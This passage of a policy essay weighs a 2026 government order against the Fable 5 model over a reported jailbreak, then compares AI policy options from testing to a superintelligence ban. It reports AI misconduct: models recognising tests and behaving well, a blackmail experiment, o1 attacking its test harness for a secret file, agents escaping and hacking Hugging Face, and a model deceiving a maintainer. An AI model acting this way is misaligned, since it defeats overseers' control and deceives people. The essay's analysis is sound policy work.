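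The Center for AI Safety was more open to the intervention. It pointed out in its newsletter that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If those safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the Center argued, Fable 5 might pose a risk serious enough to prompt government action in any other industry. The argument is sound, but whether the safeguards were easy to jailbreak was in dispute. The Center also noted that a government willing to block a model over hacking could prohibit other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI development.

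Schneier thought the order would fail for a different reason. Much of what a model can do depends on its "harness", the ordinary software that gives it tools and divides up its work. He wrote that a company in Prague had used a smaller, cheaper model with a better harness to reproduce the few abilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify. Restricting one model would therefore delay the danger only briefly. A delay could help if countries used it to agree on a response, but Schneier saw no institution capable of organising that response. He wanted publicly funded models and harnesses, so the public could see how their makers had balanced usefulness against safety.

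LeCun also opposed the ban. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he compared it to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He expected the ban to have little effect in the end, and considered it a basic flaw that American companies kept their models closed while Chinese companies released theirs.

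Other skeptics took the jailbreak as evidence that Anthropic had oversold its model. A reader of Schneier's blog quoted an article from the technology critic Ed Zitron's newsletter, which called Fable "just another large language model" with safeguards so flimsy that an anonymous researcher broke them within days. But a quick jailbreak is little evidence about a model's abilities, because a powerful model can also have weak safeguards. The same reader asked why successful cyberattacks had not increased hugely if models were so good at finding vulnerabilities. That question was reasonable in June, but Britain's cybersecurity agency later reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents from September.

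### Why people changed sides

Anthropic, known for its warnings about AI, argued in June that officials had exaggerated a danger. This was compatible with its earlier warnings, which were about the model without safeguards. It now claimed that the safeguards worked and that Amazon had not reached the abilities they blocked. But the public had to take much of this on trust from a company preparing to sell shares. Anthropic had also described Mythos as exceptionally dangerous, so it had little reason to be surprised that a report of a way into it alarmed officials.

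In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation, but in June 2026 he cited the company's own warnings as a reason to restrict it. LeCun had also made that accusation in 2025, and he now objected to restrictions on Anthropic's products. He consistently opposed limits on access, regardless of who wanted them or which company they affected.

The safety advocates who opposed the order still believed that governments should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should have this power under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, similarly told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting advanced models might sometimes be justified but needed clear rules and consistent standards.

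People's views of the order therefore depended more on what they thought of this evidence and the officials using it than on how capable they thought AI was. Someone who feared Mythos could still think a request to repair code was a poor reason to ban Fable, while someone who thought Mythos was overrated could object to the ban because it solved no problem.

### What evidence would have justified the order

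The best evidence would have been a test of whether the technique let people do things with Fable 5 that they could not do with other models. Officials could have chosen software with serious flaws that Mythos 5 could turn into a working attack but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not. They could then have given testers Fable 5 and the Amazon technique without telling them where the flaws were. If the testers had succeeded with Fable 5 and failed with the other models, the case for withdrawing Fable 5 would have been strong, even if the jailbreak was narrow. Amazon's test could not show this difference because weaker models also found the known and planted flaws it used.

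Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for judging how severe a jailbreak is, and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column below applies these criteria to what Anthropic, Moussouris and Stamos have said about the technique.

| Criterion | Question | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much does it add to existing tools? | Apparently nothing, since weaker models gave the same results |
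| Breadth | How many kinds of offensive task does it unlock? | Few: finding single flaws and, in one case, demonstrating an exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns it into an attack? | A simple request, followed by several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily can someone obtain it? | Very easily, since programmers ask for repairs every day |

Anthropic has not explained how to combine the four scores. If each runs from 0 to 3 and this technique gets 0, 1, 1 and 3, adding them gives 5 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, but multiplying them gives 0. Multiplying makes more sense for the first criterion, because being easy to find doesn't make a jailbreak more dangerous if it adds nothing to existing tools.

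Officials did not have all this information on the afternoon of 12 June, and acting before the facts are clear can be reasonable. Let *q* be the chance that the technique unlocks Mythos's abilities, *H* the harm this would do each day, and *C* the daily harm from withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is worthwhile as long as *q* × *H* is greater than *C*. In a hypothetical case where *H* is 100 times *C*, a 5% chance is enough to justify withdrawal, but withdrawal is no longer worthwhile once testing lowers the chance to 0.5%.

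By this reasoning, a request to suspend Fable 5 for a weekend could have been defensible, especially since the model had been public for only three days. Keeping it offline for 19 days is harder to justify, because Anthropic reported on the first evening that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and government testers could have confirmed this quickly. According to Anthropic, CAISI eventually tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

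Even good evidence against Fable 5 would not have justified the whole order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to selected defenders, so a way around Fable 5's classifiers was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them. A rule based on nationality was also poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could have misused the model as easily as a foreign one.

### What the episode left behind

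When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to help with the testing, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. It opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. These commitments are voluntary, but Bove pointed out that the company was preparing to go public and could not easily accept the risk that the government might switch off its models again.

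Security specialists were not satisfied, and on 2 July Moussouris argued in a post headed "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders" that the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down. In June she had predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. Her prediction was roughly right, since in later tests the Chinese model GLM-5.3 built nearly as many working exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had announced in April.

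The shutdown also gave businesses a reason to prefer open-weight models. Stamos said companies would now want at least a backup model whose weights they could keep, because they could no longer rely on American providers for critical work. He thought it lucky that few had built Fable 5 into important systems before it disappeared, since pulling the older Opus 4.8 instead would have caused systems to fail around the world. A company that switches to an open-weight model also loses the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic can apply to Fable 5, so the order may have moved some users towards models with weaker safeguards.

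OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the two cases proved the voluntary testing programme was an involuntary licensing system.

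People outside the process cannot easily judge how that system works, because the administration finalised its framework in August but did not publish it. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Secrecy may be reasonable for the benchmark, which could reveal methods of attack, but it is much harder to defend for the rules that determine whether a company may release a product.

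In October, Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for safety testing because the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and the June order, by barring foreign nationals, would have shut out most of the institute's staff.

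## Policies that follow from each reading

California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut have enacted laws on the most capable AI models. Congress has several competing proposals but has passed none. Skeptics and safety researchers support many of the same measures, but often with different goals.

### The joint statement of 2025

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people at almost everything. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, lists eleven points of agreement. It grew out of a two-day workshop at CSET, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found fewer than they expected. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

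All six agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend. They expected models to stay misaligned, often in ways that tests would miss, and recommended treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. They therefore opposed giving current systems autonomous control of anything critical, such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also wanted governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret.

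Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier written that a middle ground between the two views was hard to find, and the statement does not claim one. They think other controls can manage AI's effects even where alignment fails. The *AI 2027* team accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that control without alignment is enough. So Narayanan and Kapoor may see a chatbot jailbreak as the failure of one safeguard among several, while the *AI 2027* team may see it as an early example of how all of them could fail.

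One forecast the six shared has already failed, at least in mathematics. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP a year after the statement appeared. Their policy advice is less affected, because they chose measures they thought sensible whether progress was fast or slow.

The table below gives the usual reasons on each side. Individuals in both groups depart from them.

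| Policy | Skeptics' reason | Safety researchers' reason | Point of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Check companies' claims and warn defenders | Find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Who tests, and what a pass means |
| Incident reporting | Learn how people really misuse AI | Get early warning of a catastrophe | Which incidents count |
| Published safety information | Expose hype | Hold developers to their promises | How much companies may withhold |
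| Liability | Make companies pay for faulty products | Deter disasters | Whether paying afterwards is enough |
| Limits on agents' access | Models are unreliable | Models may have the wrong aims | Whether to relax the limits later |
| Approval before release | Mostly opposed, since harm depends on use | Stop a dangerous model in time | What a model must pass |
| Limits on open weights | Mostly opposed, since they concentrate power | Nobody can recall a released model | How much risk a release adds |
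| Compute thresholds | Arbitrary | Identify the largest models in advance | Whether size indicates danger |
| Halt or ban | Superintelligence is remote or ill-defined | Nobody could control it | Whether the danger is real |

### Independent testing and protection for testers

Someone who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot to study it usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company can then close the account or threaten legal action, even if the tester reports the flaw privately. The joint statement recommends safe harbours for independent researchers, meaning promises not to punish those who test in good faith.

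Critics of AI hype and many safety researchers both want outsiders to test models for jailbreaks, and neither group's reason depends on whether the model understood its instructions. The critics want outside testing because companies have an interest in exaggerating how good their models and safeguards are. The safety researchers want it because a developer may not find, or may not publish, the jailbreak that matters most.

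California's law, SB 53, does not require outside tests. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose for each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum, so a company could apparently report no outside involvement. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, but does not extend that protection to outside testers.

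New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's law. Legislators removed the original bill's requirement that large developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models classified as posing systemic risk.

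Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state measures, including the four that are now law, and found no safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced model. Such a safe harbour would protect people who use a model to test other systems, unlike the protection in the joint statement. It matters to the same argument because a law that requires developers to plan for cyberattacks gives them one more reason to refuse any request that resembles one, even from a tester who has the network owner's permission. Security specialists have complained about such refusals by Claude Fable 5.

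Disclose.io presents this effect as an inference and notes that companies were already refusing such requests before the laws existed. It prefers Connecticut's wording, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation. That definition excludes authorised tests, although a company can still treat the tester as an attacker.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further on testing. It would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation with a government licence, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, praised the verification provisions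 in a statement on Capitol Releases and called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date".

The two groups may not trust the same testers, however. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology that much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had come from groups with funding from a few effective altruism organisations, which tend to worry about catastrophes. A safety researcher might be more suspicious of an auditor paid by the company it audits. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's watchdog agency report every year on whether the auditors remain independent, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

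Some safety researchers also doubt how much a good test result would show. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argues in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* that models increasingly recognise tests and behave well to pass them. This is a serious problem for tests of misalignment but matters less for jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak shows a weakness whether or not the model knew it was being tested.

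### Incident reporting

Under California's law, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours for ordinary reports, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's act requires developers of its riskiest category of models to report serious incidents without undue delay. No U.S. federal law requires such reports, but the FRONTIER Act would require them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

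A jailbreak alone is not an incident under California's law. The law covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event of certain kinds. It also covers death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by loss of control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

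By that definition, Anthropic would not have had to report Amazon's way around Fable 5's safeguards. It probably would not have had to report the 2025 espionage campaign either, since nobody reported deaths or damage on that scale. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July 2026 also seems to fall outside the law, because the model deceived the project's maintainer rather than Anthropic and injured nobody. The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that three of the Act's four triggers require no harm, and one of these is loss of control of a model.

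A short reporting deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. More than a thousand OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an exercise and took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. If the incident qualified for reporting, a report filed on the last day California allows would have arrived about four weeks after it happened. New York's rule would have cut that to a little over two weeks, and only better monitoring could have cut it much further.

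LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. This matters for jailbreaks because outsiders cannot tell why a safeguard failed without seeing the conversations, as was the case with the 2025 espionage campaign.

Supporters of these laws want governments to learn about rare and dangerous events, which is the purpose that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gives for California's reporting rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, which is about routine crime, would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. These reports would provide evidence on phishing and fake images, which California's law does not cover, and could show how often criminals need a jailbreak.

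The California reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. That may suit a safety researcher who mainly wants officials to be informed, but it won't satisfy a skeptic who wants to check whether the danger is as great as companies say.

### Published safety information

California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold for large developers. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their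 testing and show regulators the documentation on request.

These laws can make a voluntary promise enforceable. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling" of its models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office accuses the leading companies of doing nothing meaningful to honour such commitments. If a company includes such a promise in its California framework, the state can fine the company for breaking it. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

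A skeptic should welcome SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The wording doesn't limit the ban to false reassurance, so a company that invented a danger to advertise its model's power might also break the law. But the attorney general would have to bring the case, and the good-faith exception would make it hard to win.

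The law also uses a form of marginal risk. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model. That exception keeps each new model release from raising the baseline.

Congress may replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte that would have overridden state rules for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about advanced AI. Purser thought the FRONTIER Act's limits on the states were narrower than the draft's. In November, three other House members outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would also require safety frameworks and incident reports. One of the three, California Democrat Sara Jacobs, called it "a floor – not a ceiling," so states could adopt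 stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Liability for serious harm

California's and New York's laws punish companies for failures such as not filing a report or not following their own frameworks, but do not make them compensate people harmed by a model. Wiley notes that New York's law explicitly does not let individuals sue under it. Victims in both states must rely on ordinary law, which California's SB 53 leaves in place.

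A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product, so a person can claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. In the United States, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make suing AI developers easier.

People can support liability for two different reasons. If jailbreaks show that a company sold an unreliable product, liability makes it pay for the defect, as a carmaker pays for faulty brakes. If jailbreaks are an early sign that developers cannot control their models, the main purpose of liability is to deter companies from taking risks that could end in disaster.

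Liability suits the first purpose better. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a company $2 billion but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the company should wait. But if it could pay at most $1 trillion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost is only $1 billion, and releasing the model is still profitable. With a faulty product that causes $50 million of harm, the company can pay the whole bill, so liability gives it a proper reason to be careful. (All of these numbers are invented.)

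This is one argument for rules that apply before a disaster. Senate negotiators are considering a duty of care that would require companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In March 2026, a coalition that the Future of Life Institute helped organise went further and called for criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm (Dawn, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). Under such a rule, executives could go to prison even if their company were bankrupt.

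Courts would also have to decide when a jailbreak makes the developer responsible. A model that a published attack breaks within ten minutes looks more like a defective product than one that experts need seven hours to break with a new method. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example is harder, because the chatbot writes an innocent email without being jailbroken. They call responsibility "extremely messy" and cite the principle that the law should put the burden on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For phishing, that might be the email provider.

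Marcus only partly fits the skeptics' side of this argument. He considers the models unreliable, but he wanted California to enact SB 1047, a bill meant to make companies accountable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. In June 2025, while Congress was considering a provision to stop states from regulating AI, Marcus wrote that real accountability would almost certainly not come to the United States soon. Congress dropped the provision, and California enacted SB 53 three months later. Marcus was too pessimistic about whether states could act, but he has been right so far about liability.

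### Agents with access to sensitive systems

An agent that can read a user's email and send messages can do much more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions. The usual precaution is to give it no more access than the task requires and to have a person approve anything irreversible. This works equally well whether an attacker has hijacked the agent, the agent has misunderstood its instructions, or it has understood and disobeyed them, so AI skeptics and safety researchers can both support it.

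Marcus calls the use of language models as agents "an accident waiting to happen" unless the technology improves radically. He agrees with Anthropic, which concluded from its blackmail experiment that companies should be cautious about giving current models sensitive information and little supervision. Schneier thinks that nobody can list every limit an agent should respect. In June 2026, he imagined an agent that is asked to book a flight the website shows as sold out, and hacks the airline to do it, though as far as anyone knew, AI had not yet done anything like this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the next month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to an assignment.

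The agreement has limits. *AI 2027* says it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once somebody has rigorously shown that a system is aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a human job. According to Marcus, Bengio has suggested banning general-purpose agents altogether, which is much stricter than anything in the joint statement.

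The law places few limits on how customers use AI agents. California requires large developers to manage the risk that models they use internally will get around oversight, but neither its law nor New York's restricts what a customer lets an agent do. The EU's act, as adopted, requires human oversight in certain high-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure. Those uses do not include managing an ordinary user's inbox, although an inbox may contain enough information for someone to empty the user's bank account.

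### Approval before release

A licensing system would require developers to get permission before releasing a sufficiently capable model. Supporters usually believe that a jailbreak could cause harm before anyone could fix the safeguard. The 2026 executive order created only a voluntary process, and the order against Fable 5 came after the model's release, without a published standard for Anthropic to meet.

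Several proposals in Congress would give the government more formal powers:

- The Senate negotiators' draft would let it block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, although a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reports that the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests.
- The SAFE AI Act would include emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.
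- A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports.
- A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and use the results to develop licensing procedures. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that the department would also have to propose options for government control, possibly including nationalisation, if superintelligence seemed likely.

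The hard part is deciding what test a model must pass. A rule that allowed no jailbreaks would block every system that the UK AI Security Institute has tested. A regulator could instead require that experts fail to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons within, say, 40 hours. Both models in the institute's comparison would fail, because experts needed only ten minutes to jailbreak one and seven hours to jailbreak the other. Anthropic's latest classifiers might pass, because its paid red-teamers spent far longer than 40 hours without finding what the company counts as a universal jailbreak.

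Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this measures the strength of a refusal instead of the harm a model causes. LeCun objects that rules of this kind protect the companies that can afford to comply. Neither objection depends on language models being weak, and not every skeptic shares them. Marcus, for example, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AI needed a safety review before wide deployment, like the one for new drugs.

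A test of resistance to jailbreaks would also implicitly set policy on open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so no capable open-weight model could pass. A regulator would have to either judge open models by what they can do without safeguards or effectively ban the dangerous ones.

### Open weights and compute thresholds

No law in California or New York bans open-weight models. A developer that publishes the weights of a model above the computing threshold must also publish a transparency report, but it cannot correct the copies that others have already downloaded. An emergency power to stop a dangerous model would let the government order a company to switch off its own servers, but the government still could not reach every copy on other people's computers.

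FAR.AI wants limits on model releases for this reason. Opponents usually object that a release adds little risk and that restrictions favour a few companies. Schneier fits neither side, because he considers capable AI dangerous but still wants public money for open models. He argues that a system can have only two of speed, intelligence and security, and that companies keep their choices secret.

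California and New York both set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations, a number that AI as Normal Technology says policymakers settled on "rather arbitrarily". The EU's act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, poses systemic risk. California counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting the work into stages.

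The main practical advantage of such a threshold is that a developer knows before training whether the law will apply. A test of dangerous abilities can be more relevant, but only once there is a model to test. California has told its technology department to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that are easy to apply early and that outsiders can verify.

A fixed computing threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so California's threshold would no longer cover it, although it would be just as capable. After three years it would fall below the EU's threshold too. California's legislature anticipated this problem, writing in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic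 risks and need further laws.

Jailbreak research gives compute thresholds little direct support. In the UK institute's data, a model's capability explained little of its resistance to attack, so the compute used to build a model is unlikely to predict how easily it can be jailbroken. Schneier also pointed out that a better harness can make up for a smaller model. A threshold can still be a sensible way to decide who must carry out safety tests, as long as nobody uses it as a substitute for the test results.

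### A halt, or a ban on superintelligence

MIRI's case for stopping starts from the claim that existing methods cannot make a superintelligent AI safe. In its memo, MIRI quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. MIRI adds that, without a breakthrough, many experts expect a rogue superintelligence to destroy every country, including the one that built it. If so, no country gains by winning the race to build one. MIRI also cites an argument that regulation could work, and says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have voiced support for a coordinated halt.

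MIRI uses jailbreaks as evidence that the friendly assistant is a superficial persona. It writes that "with just a few words" people can jailbreak every AI system so far. This is true of some models but misleading about the best protected ones, which take specialists many hours to jailbreak. A jailbreak also shows that a user can push the model out of its role, but doesn't show what the model would do if left alone.

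Some of MIRI's other examples are more relevant to a ban. In one, OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise in which a fault kept the target computer from starting. The model scanned its surroundings, found a way into the program running the test, and used it to get the secret file. Nobody had told the model to attack the test itself. The example shows a model pursuing a goal in a way its developer did not foresee, but using it to argue that AI could cause human extinction requires further assumptions about how capable AI will become and whether people could still stop it.

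Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to keep developers from avoiding the restrictions by moving abroad.

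The sponsors of the ban on superintelligence rely on cases in which companies lost control of their own systems, especially OpenAI's agents, rather than on users jailbreaking chatbots. This evidence suits their purpose because the ban is a response to misalignment, and stopping future models would do nothing about jailbreaks of the models people already use.

The two readings conflict over the bill's definition of superintelligence. The bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. It separately covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Someone impressed by the mathematical results of 2026 might think the first definition already applies to existing models, which would make the ban far more drastic than its name suggests. A skeptic who thinks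 language models lack real understanding might say that no system meets that definition or ever will.

Skeptics oppose a ban for different reasons. Bender and Hanna treat Sanders's concern as part of the hype. The AI Futures Project says Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Marcus, who is less dismissive, wrote in 2025 that waiting until people understand the risks might not be a bad idea, even if it took centuries, but that there was almost no chance society would do it.

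Safety researchers are divided as well. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. But groups such as AVERI support audits because of many of the same worries. Audits are based on the assumption that companies will keep building more capable models. People who think current methods cannot work see little value in auditing how carefully a company applies them.

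### Downstream defences

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative is to strengthen defences downstream of the model, for instance by patching software faster. Some people call this resilience, and its appeal is that it protects against misuse of any model, including those that need no jailbreak.

Some of these measures are already policy. The June 2026 executive order requires CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to issue binding directives on protecting government systems and to widen access to AI tools for defence, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order also requires a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate their work on AI and cybersecurity. The NCSC's findings on the 2026 attacks support this approach.

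According to the joint statement, wider use of AI can help defenders prepare, so support for resilience is not limited to skeptics. The disagreement is over how much resilience can achieve. Amodei pointed out that a company can install a software update within hours, but a vaccine may take years. Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost that resilience imposes on everyone else, but they see no legal way to make them do so.

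Safeguards and resilience can support each other. Under the UK AI Security Institute's idea of an "adaptation buffer", even people who doubt refusals have a reason to improve them, and even people who trust refusals have a reason to plan for their failure.

### Marcus's four options and different architectures

Marcus (2025) described four options. Society could keep feeding data and instructions into language models and hope that they become honest. It could shut down the models, or some uses of them, until researchers solve their problems. It could hold companies accountable for major harm. Or it could look for other kinds of AI that are easier to understand and actually follow instructions. He rejected the first on the evidence, thought the second and third politically unlikely, and hoped for the fourth.

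Marcus cites much of the same evidence as MIRI, including jailbreaks, Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and Elon Musk's failure to make his company's chatbot, Grok, behave as he wanted. MIRI complains that developers "grow" AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they can only patch faults without understanding the causes. Marcus has made nearly the same complaint for years, but while MIRI concludes that developers should stop, he concludes that they should build a different kind of AI.

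Nobody has yet shown that the kind of system Marcus proposes can match language models across the tasks they now do. He attributes this to a lack of funding for alternatives, since investors can profit from language models immediately. Governments could pay for some of this research. California's SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and ethical AI, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

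A more obedient architecture would also solve only part of the problem. A system that followed its developer's rules perfectly would resist most jailbreaks, and MIRI might find it less frightening. But it would still write a phishing email for a criminal, because it would have no way to verify who was asking.
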